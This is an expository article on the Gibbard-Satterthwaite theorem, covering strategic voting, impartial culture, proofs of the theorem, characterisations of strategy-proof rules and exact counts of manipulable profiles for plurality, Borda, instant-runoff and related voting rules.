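# The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and how often voting rules can be manipulated

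## Voting rules, manipulation and random voters

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published another in 1975. They proved that any election method that can produce at least three different winners either lets one fixed voter decide every result or gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to misreport their preferences. The practical importance of this depends on how often such situations arise, which the theorem does not establish. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have been trying to estimate this since the 1970s. Their answers vary with the election method, the number of voters and the assumptions they make about what voters want.

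### Rankings, profiles and rules

An election has n voters and m alternatives, which may be candidates, bills or restaurants. Each voter has a ranking, a strict order of the alternatives from best to worst. Three alternatives a, b and c allow six rankings: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. In general, m alternatives allow m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 rankings. A profile lists one ranking for each voter, so there are (m!)ⁿ profiles. A voting rule, or social choice function, assigns exactly one winner to every profile, so it must include a way to break any ties.

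Four rules come up repeatedly. Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places. The Borda rule gives an alternative m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero for a last place, and elects the alternative with the most points. The two-round runoff keeps the two alternatives with the most first places and elects the one that more voters prefer. Instant-runoff voting removes the alternative with the fewest first places, recounts first places among the rest, and repeats until one is left. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, describes plurality and the two runoff methods as the most widely used rules in large single-winner political elections. Most countries with a two-round system hold the second round as a separate vote. Here, as in Durand's paper, each voter submits one ranking that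 is used for both rounds, which doesn't change the result when voters are honest but rules out some tactics.

These rules can elect three different winners from the same votes. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, reproduce a 1784 example by the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, for whom the Borda rule is named. Of 21 voters, one has the ranking abc, seven have acb, seven bca and six cba. Plurality elects a, which has eight first places against seven for b and six for c. Both runoff methods, which always agree with three alternatives, eliminate c. Its six supporters prefer b to a, so b wins 13 to 8. The Borda rule elects c, with a score of 26 against 21 for b and 16 for a. c is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote (13 to 8 in both cases).

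### What counts as manipulation

A voter manipulates a rule if, with all other ballots unchanged, they submit a false ranking and get a winner they truly prefer to the one their honest ranking would have produced. A profile is manipulable if at least one voter can do this, and a rule is strategy-proof if it has no manipulable profile.

When Borda's 21 voters use plurality, the six with the ranking cba get their last choice, a. They would prefer b, but if only one of them puts b first, a and b tie with eight first places each. If ties go to the alternative that comes earlier in the alphabet, a still wins. No other voter can do better by changing their vote, so the profile is not manipulable. Two of the six acting together could elect b, but manipulation by groups needs its own definition. Here, "manipulation" without qualification means manipulation by a single voter.

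*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives an example of a Borda election that one voter can manipulate alone. There are two voters and four alternatives. The first voter's ranking is abcd and the second's is cadb. The second voter wants c to win, and c's main rival is a, which this voter honestly ranks second. The second voter therefore reports cdba, moving a to the bottom.

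| Alternative | Points when the second voter reports cadb (true) | Points when the second voter reports cdba (false) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| b | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| c | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| d | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Winner** | **a** | **c** |

The false ballot works by moving two points from a to alternatives that are too far behind to win even with the extra points. It leaves c's score unchanged.

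The first voter could respond by reporting abdc, which would tie all four alternatives at three points and make a the winner again under an alphabetical tie-break. The definition requires only that there is a false ballot that benefits the voter who casts it. It doesn't depend on how the first voter might respond, or on whether the second voter knows the first ballot, could work out which false ballot to cast, or would be willing to cast it.

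A voting rule is onto if every alternative wins at some profile. It is a dictatorship if one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Nobody can manipulate a dictatorship, since the dictator has no need to and the other voters have no influence. An anonymous rule ignores which voter cast which ballot, so swapping two voters' ballots never changes the winner. A neutral rule treats all alternatives alike, so if every voter swaps a and b on the ballot, a and b also swap in the outcome.

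A voting rule cannot always be both anonymous and neutral, although both seem like minimal requirements for an election. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a throughout gives the same three rankings, but held by different voters. An anonymous rule must therefore elect the same alternative as before, while a neutral rule must elect the one that replaced it. The conflict arises only from ties. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is anonymous but favours a, while plurality with ties going to the first voter's favourite is neutral but favours that voter.

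### Impartial culture

How often a voting rule can be manipulated depends on the probability assigned to each profile. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) point out that for any rule one can put all the probability on profiles where nobody can manipulate, so no positive lower bound on the frequency can hold for every distribution.

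The usual model of random voters is impartial culture, under which each voter's ranking is an independent and uniformly random draw from all m! rankings of the m alternatives. Gehrlein and Lepelley describe such models with an urn. For impartial culture, the urn holds equal numbers of balls in m! colours, one for each ranking, and each voter draws a ball, takes the ranking of that colour and puts the ball back. With n voters, every profile then has the same probability, 1/(m!)ⁿ, so the probability that a rule is manipulable can be found by counting the manipulable profiles and dividing by (m!)ⁿ.

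Friedgut and colleagues credit the assumption to the economist Duncan Black's work of 1958. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, trace its first use to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. Guilbaud's paper, *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, studied a different problem, how often majority voting produces a cycle in which one majority prefers a to b, another b to c and a third c to a. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet had shown that this can happen. Guilbaud let each of three voters hold any of the six rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and found a cycle in 12 of them, or 5.6 per cent. The share rises to 7.0 per cent with five voters and 8.4 per cent with 25, and approaches 8.77 per cent as the electorate grows. Monjardet,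 in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, remarks that English-speaking authors mostly cited the paper for the 8.77 per cent figure, which Guilbaud derived by "the usual means" without explaining further.

Guilbaud meant these figures as a baseline, not as estimates for real assemblies. He compared the exercise to giving a probability of 1/6 to rolling a one because a die has six faces. If cycles turned up much more than one time in ten over a long run of observations, there would be reason to look for a specific cause in how opinions in those assemblies were opposed.

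Later researchers have mostly kept to this modest view of impartial culture, using it as a baseline without claiming that it is realistic. Gehrlein and Lepelley call it the "purest" assumption because it gives no alternative an advantage over another, and they insist that nobody has ever proposed it as realistic. They argue that it exaggerates the frequency of majority cycles because it keeps every head-to-head contest close, so a paradox of this kind that is rare under impartial culture should be even rarer in real elections. Applying that reasoning to manipulation would require further evidence. Boehmer and colleagues surveyed experiments on elections at three large artificial intelligence conferences up to 2023 and found impartial culture in 54.6 per cent of the papers that used ranked ballots. They agree that it produces unrealistic elections, but they accept it as a "common yardstick"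 if researchers also try other models. It is useful for comparison because it has no parameters to set, so everyone who uses it uses the same distribution.

### Plurality with three voters

Guilbaud's 216 profiles are few enough that every case of manipulation under plurality can be counted. In this count, ties go to the alternative that comes first alphabetically.

Suppose first that at least two of the three voters share a first choice. That alternative wins. The voters who ranked it first cannot get a better result, and any third voter who ranked it lower cannot change the result alone, so none of these profiles is manipulable.

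In the remaining profiles, the three voters have three different first choices. There are six ways to assign the first choices and two ways for each voter to order the other alternatives, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 profiles. Each alternative has one first place, so a wins on the tie-break. The voter who put a first already has their first choice. The voter who put b first cannot get b elected, but can elect c by putting c first, and gains if their true ranking is bca. Similarly, the voter who put c first can elect b by putting b first, and gains if their true ranking is cba.

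| Ranking of the voter who puts b first | Ranking of the voter who puts c first | Profiles | Voters who can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| bac | cab | 12 | none |
| bca | cab | 12 | the one who puts b first |
| bac | cba | 12 | the one who puts c first |
| bca | cba | 12 | both |

So 36 profiles are manipulable, and under impartial culture the probability that a profile is manipulable is 36/216 = 1/6. These are exactly the tied profiles in which a majority prefers some other alternative to a. They include all 12 of Guilbaud's cycles. In the other 24, b or c is a Condorcet winner that plurality does not elect.

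The figure of 1/6 is the share of profiles in which somebody has a profitable lie available. Friedgut and colleagues work with a different measure, the manipulation power of a voter. Draw a profile at random, then draw one more ranking at random from all m! and let the voter submit it in place of the true one. The voter's manipulation power is the probability that this random ballot gets them a winner they prefer. (The draw may happen to return the true ranking, in which case nothing changes and the attempt fails.)

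In the example, one particular voter's true ranking is bca with probability 1/6. For that voter to be able to manipulate, the other two must put a and c first, in either order, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The probability of both is 1/6 × 2/9 = 1/27. The case where the voter's true ranking is cba has probability 1/27 too, so the voter can manipulate with probability 2/27. A random ballot succeeds only if it has the right alternative on top, as two of the six rankings do, so the voter's manipulation power is 2/27 × 1/3 = 2/81. The three voters' powers sum to 6/81, or 2/27.

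This is less than half of 1/6, and two differences with opposite effects explain the gap. Adding up the voters' powers counts a profile twice when two voters can gain there. The 36 manipulable profiles contain 12 + 12 + 2 × 12 = 48 opportunities, which raises 36/216 to 48/216, or 2/9. But a voter who picks a ballot at random misses two opportunities in three, which reduces the total to 2/9 × 1/3 = 2/27.

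If S is the share of manipulable profiles, the sum of the manipulation powers lies between S/m! and nS. The lower limit holds because at every manipulable profile, some voter can manipulate successfully with at least one of the m! possible ballots. The upper limit holds because none of the n voters can have a power greater than S. With many voters or many alternatives, the share and the sum can therefore differ greatly, and a small value of one does not by itself make the other small.

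The sum also does not show how the power is divided among the voters. If ties go to the first voter's favourite instead of being broken alphabetically, 36 profiles are again manipulable and the powers again sum to 2/27, but the first voter now has none and the other two have 1/27 each.

The theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile among the 216, and plurality has 36. In a larger election, with a hundred voters and three alternatives, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles, a number with 78 digits. A rule that could be manipulated at only a handful of them would be strategy-proof for every practical purpose. Friedgut and colleagues raise this possibility, that manipulation might be available "only very rarely" and so not be worth worrying about. The theorem establishes that every reasonable rule can be manipulated at some profile, but leaves open how often.

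## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

Because anonymous and neutral rules exclude dictators by design, it may seem that a dictatorship is an odd thing to find at the end of an argument about honest voting. The theorem makes the connection in one line:

> If there are at least three alternatives, every voting rule that is onto and strategy-proof is a dictatorship.

A slightly stronger version drops the assumption that every alternative can win. The range of a rule is the set of alternatives that win at some profile. If the range contains at least three alternatives and the rule is strategy-proof, then one fixed voter's favourite within the range always wins. This version matters when the rule never elects some candidate on the ballot. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states that any method that picks a single winner from ranked ballots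 without using chance is manipulable, dictatorial or limited to at most two possible outcomes. He adds that the result holds whether or not voters may rank alternatives as equal.

The theorem doesn't apply to a method that can end in a tie. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate such a method until we know how ties are broken, because a voter can't tell which outcome is better without knowing what a tie leads to.

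### From conjecture to theorem

The background to the theorem is a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered functions that turn every profile into a ranking for the whole group, whereas a voting rule produces only a winner. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, gives the usual form of Arrow's conditions. The function must accept every profile. If every voter prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. The group's order of x and y must depend only on how the voters order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies all three conditions.

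According to *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009), the economist William Vickrey argued in 1960 that independence, together with the condition that extra support never hurts an alternative, makes manipulation impossible. He conjectured that the converse is also true. If so, Arrow's theorem would imply that only dictatorships are immune to manipulation.

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson made the general conjecture a year later. Their paper *Stability in voting* (1961) was mainly about when majority voting has a stable outcome, and they remarked only in passing that a procedure in which insincere voting never benefits the voter seemed unlikely to exist. Neither tried to prove it. In *An Interview with Michael Dummett*, which Fara and Salles recorded in 2004, Dummett recalled thinking that a proof would be "frightfully difficult". He learned that others had found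 one only when he read a survey by the economist Amartya Sen while preparing his own book on voting. He then worked out his own proof before looking at Gibbard's, and was annoyed to find that he could have done it at any time. He included it in the book because supporters of the single transferable vote, the multi-winner relative of instant-runoff voting, had claimed that their system left no room for tactical voting.

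Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a broader theorem about game forms. A game form gives each player a set of strategies and assigns an outcome to every combination of them, but doesn't specify the players' preferences. A strategy can be a ranked ballot, a set of grades, a list of approved candidates or a plan for voting in several rounds. A strategy is dominant for a player if it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other players do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and every player has a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold, then some player can force any of the outcomes alone.

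The theorem about ranked ballots does not cover approval voting, in which voters approve as many alternatives as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Suppose ties go to the alphabetically first alternative and a voter's ranking is bac. If the others have given a and b five approvals each and c none, the voter must approve b but not a for b to win. If the others have given a five approvals, b none and c six, the voter must approve a to prevent c from winning. No single ballot is best in both situations, so the voter has no dominant strategy, regardless of which ballots count as honest.

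The theorem about voting rules now follows. Under a strategy-proof rule, the honest ranking is a dominant strategy for every voter, so by Gibbard's theorem, some voter can force any outcome in the range. That voter can't do better by lying, so their honest ballot must already elect their favourite of those outcomes.

Gibbard proved the game-form theorem using Arrow's theorem. He first chose a dominant strategy for each player and each possible ranking, which turns the game form into an ordinary voting rule with rankings as ballots. To decide whether the group ranks x above y, he moved x and y to the top of every ballot, kept each voter's order between the two, put everything else in a fixed order below, and checked which of the two won. He showed that these pairwise results form a group ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, that ranking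 has a dictator, who is also a dictator in the game form.

Mark Satterthwaite had reached the same result independently in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish the result in its thesis form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's paper, so in 1975 he published a version that tied it to Arrow's theorem. His proof differs from Gibbard's. Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, describes it as an induction on the number of voters. With three alternatives, a rule for n + 1 voters amounts to six rules for n voters, one for each ranking that the additional voter might submit. If nobody can manipulate the large rule, nobody can manipulate any of the six, so each must already be a dictatorship or a rule that excludes some alternative. Satterthwaite then went through the ways of combining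 six such rules and discarded those that would give the additional voter a reason to lie. Seventeen classes remained, all of them dictatorships or rules that exclude an alternative. Satterthwaite's article refers readers to the thesis for much of this checking.

The 1975 article also made Vickrey's link exact by showing that strategy-proof rules correspond one-to-one with group-ranking functions that satisfy independence and Arrow's other positive conditions. Satterthwaite took this as a new reason to accept those conditions. Anyone who wants voters to have no reason to lie is committed to independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though it can look arbitrary. With three or more alternatives, though, the only rules and functions in this correspondence are dictatorships.

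### Strategy-proof rules are monotonic

Later proofs are much shorter. The one below changes the ballots one at a time to find the voter at whom the result flips. The economist John Geanakoplos introduced this idea for Arrow's theorem, and Philip Reny adapted it to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Proofs in this field are easy to get slightly wrong. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) put two of Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem into a form that a computer could check, derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from them, and found gaps in the published literature.

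The argument uses one new definition. Suppose a wins at some profile, and some voters then change their ballots, but every alternative that was below a on a voter's ballot stays below a on that ballot. A rule is monotonic if a always still wins after such a change.

This monotonicity condition is demanding enough that plurality fails it, even though an additional first place never hurts an alternative under plurality. With alphabetical tie-breaking and the rankings abc, bca and cab, a wins a three-way tie. If the second voter changes from bca to cba, a stays last on that ballot, so nothing overtakes it, but c now has two first places and wins.

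Every strategy-proof rule is monotonic. It is enough to consider one voter's change at a time. Suppose a wins when the voter submits the ranking R, and a different alternative, b, wins when the same voter submits R′ and nobody else changes. A voter whose true ranking is R must not gain by submitting R′, so R has a above b. Nothing overtakes a in the change from R to R′, so R′ also has a above b. A voter whose true ranking is R′ therefore gets b by voting honestly but could get a, which they prefer, by submitting R. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so a must still win. In the plurality example, where monotonicity fails, the voter with the ranking bca gains by submitting cba.

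The converse also holds, as *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) shows in a few lines. Suppose that the rule is monotonic, and that *a* wins if a voter is honest but *b*, which the voter prefers, wins if they lie. Now consider the honest ballot with *b* moved to the top. Nothing has overtaken *a* compared with the honest ballot, because *b* was already above *a*, so *a* wins. But nothing has overtaken *b* compared with the lie, so *b* also wins, which is a contradiction.

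Two consequences of monotonicity do most of the work in what follows.

If some voters raise b on their ballots and change nothing else, the winner either stays the same or becomes b. Suppose an alternative x other than b wins after the change. Undoing the change only lowers b, so no alternative moves above x on any ballot, and x must also have won before the change.

If the rule is also onto, it respects unanimity, meaning that a wins whenever every voter ranks a first. Since the rule is onto, a wins at some profile. If every voter then moves a to the top and rearranges the alternatives below it in any way, nothing overtakes a, so a still wins. These changes can produce any profile where all voters rank a first. It follows that b can never win when every voter prefers c to b. If b did win, the voters could all move c to the top without letting anything overtake b, so b would still win even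 though every voter ranked c first, which contradicts unanimity.

### The pivotal voter

Suppose there are three alternatives and every voter ranks them acb. By unanimity, a wins. Now let the voters change their ballots one at a time, each moving b from the bottom to the top in two steps, first from acb to abc and then from abc to bac. Once every voter has done this, b is first on every ballot and wins. Each step only raises b, so the winner can change only from a to b, and it must do so at some point. Call the voter whose move changes the winner voter k. Voter k's first step leaves b below a, so no alternative overtakes a and a still wins. The winner therefore changes when voter k swaps a and b.

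The rest of the proof considers six profiles in turn. The voters before k all have the same ballot, as do the voters after k. If k is the first or last voter, one of these groups is empty, but the proof still holds.

| Profile | Voters before k | Voter k | Voters after k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bac | abc | acb | a |
| 2 | bac | bac | acb | b |
| 3 | bca | bac | cab | b |
| 4 | bca | abc | cab | a |
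| 5 | cba | acb | cab | a |
| 6 | cba | acb | cba | a |

Profiles 1 and 2 are the situations just before and just after the flip.

Between profiles 2 and 3, b stays at the top of the ballots of voter k and everyone before k, and at the bottom of the rest. No alternative moves above b on any ballot, so b still wins.

Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in that voter k has raised a above b, so the winner is a or b. If b won, it would also win at profile 1, because b has the same position on every ballot in both profiles and no alternative moves from below b to above it. But a wins at profile 1, so a wins at profile 4.

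Between profiles 4 and 5, a stays last for the voters before k, first for voter k and second for the voters after k, who don't change their ballots. So a still wins.

In profile 6, the voters after k have raised b above a, so the winner is a or b. Every voter now prefers c to b, which rules out b. So a wins, even though only voter k ranks it first and everybody else ranks it last.

We can change profile 6 into any profile in which voter k ranks a first without any alternative overtaking a, because a stays at the top of voter k's ballot and is already last on every other ballot. So a wins whenever voter k ranks it first.

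The choice of a was arbitrary, so for each alternative there is a voter who can secure it by ranking it first. This must be the same voter for every alternative. If voter k could secure a and another voter could secure b, both would have to win when k ranked a first and the other voter ranked b first, but only one alternative can win. Voter k is therefore a dictator, which proves the theorem for three alternatives.

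With more than three alternatives, every step of the proof works unchanged if c stands throughout for "c, followed by all the remaining alternatives in some fixed order". The ballot acb, for example, becomes a, then c and the others, then b.

The proof extends to the stronger version of the theorem, which covers rules with at least three alternatives in their range. The proof that strategy-proof rules are monotonic compares only a and b, each of which wins at some profile. So a keeps winning even if alternatives outside the range overtake it, and it makes no difference where voters rank those alternatives. Removing them from every ballot leaves an onto, strategy-proof rule for the alternatives in the range.

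### The rules that nobody can manipulate

Each condition in the theorem excludes a rule that is strategy-proof. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule has no dictator and no manipulable profile, since a voter who prefers a can only help b by voting falsely. With three alternatives, a majority vote between a and b that ignores c is also strategy-proof, but it is not onto, because c loses even when every voter ranks it first. A rule that always elects a is not onto either, and it is strategy-proof because ballots don't affect the result. Dictatorships are also strategy-proof.

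There are no others of a different kind. For ballots that are strict rankings, the strategy-proof rules are exactly these:

- rules with one possible winner;
- rules with two possible winners, a and b, where the result depends only on which voters prefer a to b, and where a never loses by gaining supporters;
- rules with three or more possible winners, where one fixed voter's favourite among them always wins.

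The description of rules with two outcomes follows from monotonicity. If a beats b with a certain set of supporters, a still wins when it gains more, and how voters rank the other alternatives doesn't affect the result. Such rules include simple majority, a two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo, and a chair's veto.

With three voters and three alternatives one can count every strategy-proof rule. For the pair a and b, there are 18 rules under which both can win:

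| Condition for electing a instead of b | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| One particular voter prefers a | 3 |
| Two particular voters both prefer a | 3 |
| At least one of two particular voters prefers a | 3 |
| All three voters prefer a | 1 |
| At least two of the three prefer a | 1 |
| At least one of the three prefers a | 1 |
| One particular voter and at least one of the others prefer a | 3 |
| One particular voter prefers a, or both of the others do | 3 |

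The three possible pairs give 54 rules. Adding the three rules with a constant winner and the three dictatorships over all the alternatives makes 60. Of these 60 rules, only the three dictatorships over all the alternatives are onto. An election of this size has 3²¹⁶ possible voting rules, a 104-digit number, because each of the 216 profiles can have any of three winners.

If voters could rank alternatives as equal, the list would be a little longer. Gibbard's example is a serial dictatorship, in which a second voter (the "prime henchman") chooses among the alternatives tied for the dictator's favorite. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the second voter has some influence, but this seems little better than an ordinary dictatorship.

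### Payments, restricted preferences and lotteries

The theorem assumes that voters can hold any ranking and that the ballots alone fix a single winner, and one can escape by giving up either assumption. Payments change what counts as an outcome. Suppose one voter would pay 10 to have a instead of b, while two others would pay 6 and 3 for b. The group elects a, which is worth more in total, and charges the first voter 9, the loss that this voter's participation causes the other two. A voter who exaggerates can change the result only by paying more than the change is worth to them, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The theorem doesn't forbid this, because an outcome now includes a bill, and everyone prefers a smaller bill to a larger one, so not every ranking of outcomes is possible. Preferences can also be restricted without money. If the alternatives lie on a line, such as possible tax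 rates, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, then preferences are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of voters, the median favourite beats every other alternative in a majority vote. A rule that elects the median is strategy-proof, because a voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can move it only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the result further away. Both escapes depend on facts about the voters that no voting rule can guarantee. (Computational difficulty, another proposed defence, leaves the manipulable profiles in place and tries to make the profitable lies hard to find.)

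The other assumption that can be dropped is that chance plays no role. Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and elects the alternative it ranks first. A voter has no reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone determines the winner. Another of Gibbard's examples draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. A false ballot can change the result of that vote only by electing the alternative the voter likes less.

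In his 1977 paper, Gibbard asked whether there were better rules among those that assign each alternative a probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule by misreporting their ranking to get a lottery with a higher expected utility. The rule is strategy-proof only if no voter can do this under any utilities that fit their ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or allows only two fixed alternatives to win. The two examples above are therefore typical of strategy-proof rules that use chance.

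Mild requirements on the outcome narrow the set of strategy-proof rules further. If all voters have the ranking abc, the random-pair method draws b and c one time in three and elects b, which everyone likes less than a. Gibbard showed that with three or more alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that never elects an alternative everyone likes less than another must choose a dictator at random, perhaps with unequal chances. Such a rule can still leave everyone worse off than necessary. For example, if two voters have the rankings acb and bca, and each values their first choice at 1, c at 0.9 and their last choice at 0, drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected value of 0.5, whereas electing c would give each 0.9. A strategy-proof rule that also avoids such losses must have a single fixed dictator.

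Random dictatorship is fair to voters before the draw, and it gives a minority a chance of winning in proportion to its size. But a candidate ranked first by one per cent of voters wins one time in a hundred, whatever the other 99 per cent think. Gibbard called his examples "unattractive" and considered any mixture of this kind a grossly defective way for a community to decide.

### One manipulable profile

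The theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile but does not show how much the manipulating voter gains there. Rankings record only order, so a change in the winner from a voter's second choice to their first counts the same whether the voter prefers the first slightly or strongly.

The theorem also does not show that a voter could recognise an opportunity to manipulate. In the three-voter plurality election, a voter with the ranking bca gains by putting c first if the other two have put a and c first. If the other two have put a and b first, the same lie turns a win for b, the voter's favourite, into a three-way tie that is broken in favour of a, the voter's last choice. Much of the appeal of a strategy-proof rule is that voters would not have to guess how others will vote.

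The theorem alone cannot show that more than a tiny fraction of profiles are manipulable. Suppose a rule for three alternatives always picks one voter's top choice, except at a single profile where that voter's ranking is abc, every other voter prefers b to a, and b wins. This rule is not a dictatorship, so by the theorem it must be manipulable. At the exceptional profile, the would-be dictator gets b but can get a by submitting acb. Each of the other n − 1 voters can gain at two profiles, where everyone else's ballots match the exceptional profile and the voter's true ranking is one of the two other rankings with b above a. Submitting the ballot that completes the exceptional profile then changes the winner from a to b. No other profile is manipulable, so the rule has 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1 manipulable profiles. With three voters, that is 5 of 216 profiles, compared with 36 for plurality.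 With ten voters, it is 19 of more than 60 million.

Such a rule meets every condition of the theorem, though nobody would propose it. A lower bound on the frequency of manipulation that holds for all rules must therefore allow for rules that are almost dictatorships. This is why the quantitative versions of the theorem measure how far a rule is from being a dictatorship.

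## Exact counts for small electorates

The Nitzan-Kelly index is the share of profiles that are manipulable. With three voters and three alternatives, it is 2.3 per cent (5 of 216 profiles) for the near-dictatorial rule and 16.7 per cent (36 of 216) for plurality.

Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, traces the index to work by the economists Shmuel Nitzan in 1985 and Jerry Kelly in 1988. Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, explains why other measures had failed. One measure counted only small lies, because other voters might notice a large one. Unlike counting profiles, this gives every manipulable rule the same grade, since proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem show that if voters can manipulate a rule at all, some voter can do it by swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their ranking.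 Another idea was to grade rules by how much a manipulator needs to know, but nobody had found a precise way to measure that.

### The Borda rule against random rules

The Borda rule has long had a reputation for being easy to manipulate. Kelly retells a story in which critics told Borda that voters would put their favourite's strongest rivals last, and Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." Kelly wanted to know whether other rules are harder to manipulate.

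With two voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, the Borda rule is manipulable at 14 of 36 profiles. There are 3³⁶ possible rules for an election of this size, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, so Kelly sampled 50,000 by having a computer pick a winner at random for each profile, leaving out dictatorships and rules with fewer than three possible winners. On average these rules were manipulable at 30.9 profiles, and only one did as well as Borda. With three voters, Borda is manipulable at 51 of 216 profiles, while the sampled rules averaged 204.3 and none had fewer than 184.

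These averages follow from a short calculation. Under a random rule, an honest ballot is equally likely to elect the voter's first, second or last choice, and each of the voter's five possible lies also elects a random candidate. If the honest result is the first choice, no lie can help. If it is the second choice, all five lies fail with probability (2/3)⁵ = 32/243, and if it is the last choice, with probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243. So the probability that a voter cannot gain by lying is (1 + 32/243 + 1/243)/3 = 92/243, or about 38 per cent. The probability that none of the three voters can gain is (92/243)³, or about 5.4 per cent, so on average 204.3 of the 216 profiles are manipulable.

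Random rules do badly because they ignore what the ballots contain, so beating them is a low standard. Kelly therefore repeated the exercise for two voters with rules that meet some reasonable requirement. Requiring anonymity hardly changed the average number of manipulable profiles (30.6), and neither did requiring neutrality (31.0). Only nine rules are both anonymous and neutral, and each is manipulable at 24 or 30 profiles. If the two rankings are abc and bac, swapping a and b has the same effect as swapping the voters, so all nine rules must perversely elect c, which both voters rank last.

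Other requirements made far more difference. Among rules that never elect an alternative when both voters prefer the same other alternative, the average fell to 16.5. Among 1,000 rules under which extra support never hurts the winner, it was 13.4, slightly below Borda's 14. Kelly could not show that this sample was uniform, however. The Borda rule is therefore about average among sensible rules for an election of this size.

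### Familiar rules and the treatment of ties

In 1999 Fuad Aleskerov and E. Kurbanov published computer results for 26 rules. *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules* (Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, 2011) covers ten rules with three or four alternatives. The researchers checked every profile for three, four and five voters and used random samples for larger electorates of up to 100. For three alternatives and three or four voters, with ties broken alphabetically, their figures match those from 1999 for all but one rule.

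Antiplurality elects the alternative with the fewest last places. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes every alternative with a below-average Borda score, and Coombs's rule repeatedly removes the one with the most last places.

The 2011 study also let rules return several tied winners, which requires an assumption about how voters compare sets of winners. A cautious voter looks first at the worst alternative in each set, and a hopeful voter looks first at the best. For example, a cautious voter with the ranking abc prefers an outright win for b to a three-way tie, while a hopeful voter with the same ranking prefers the tie, because a might still win.

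The table gives the percentage of manipulable profiles with three alternatives.

| Rule | 3 voters, alphabetical | 3 voters, cautious | 3 voters, hopeful | 4 voters, alphabetical | 4 voters, cautious | 4 voters, hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 16.7 | 22.2 | 0 | 18.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Antiplurality | 26.4 | 11.1 | 61.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Borda | 23.6 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 40.3 |
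| Instant-runoff | 11.1 | 22.2 | 0 | 9.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 11.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Nanson | 11.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Coombs | 22.2 | 22.2 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

With three voters, how ties are treated can move a rule from one end of the ranking to the other. Antiplurality does better than Borda if voters are cautious and worse than every other rule in the table if they are hopeful. Plurality shows why this happens. Its only ties are at the 48 profiles where the three voters have different first choices, and any voter there can turn the tie into an outright win for their second choice. Cautious voters prefer that win to the tie, so all 48 profiles are manipulable, while hopeful voters prefer the tie, so none are. With alphabetical tie-breaking, 36 are manipulable.

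With three voters, instant-runoff voting has 24 manipulable profiles if it breaks ties by eliminating the alphabetically last of the tied alternatives. In a three-way tie, c is eliminated and the second choice of c's supporter wins. If the winner is a, any voter with the ranking bca gains by putting c first, which elects c. If the winner is b, any voter with the ranking acb gains in the same way. Each case covers 12 profiles.

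Aleskerov and colleagues conclude that alphabetical tie-breaking understates how manipulable most rules are. Suppose four voters use plurality, with two ranking a first, one ranking b first and one whose full ranking is cba. If the last voter switches to b, then a and b tie. The switch gains nothing under alphabetical tie-breaking, which still elects a, but it helps if the tie is left unresolved, because this voter prefers a tie between a and b to a win for a.

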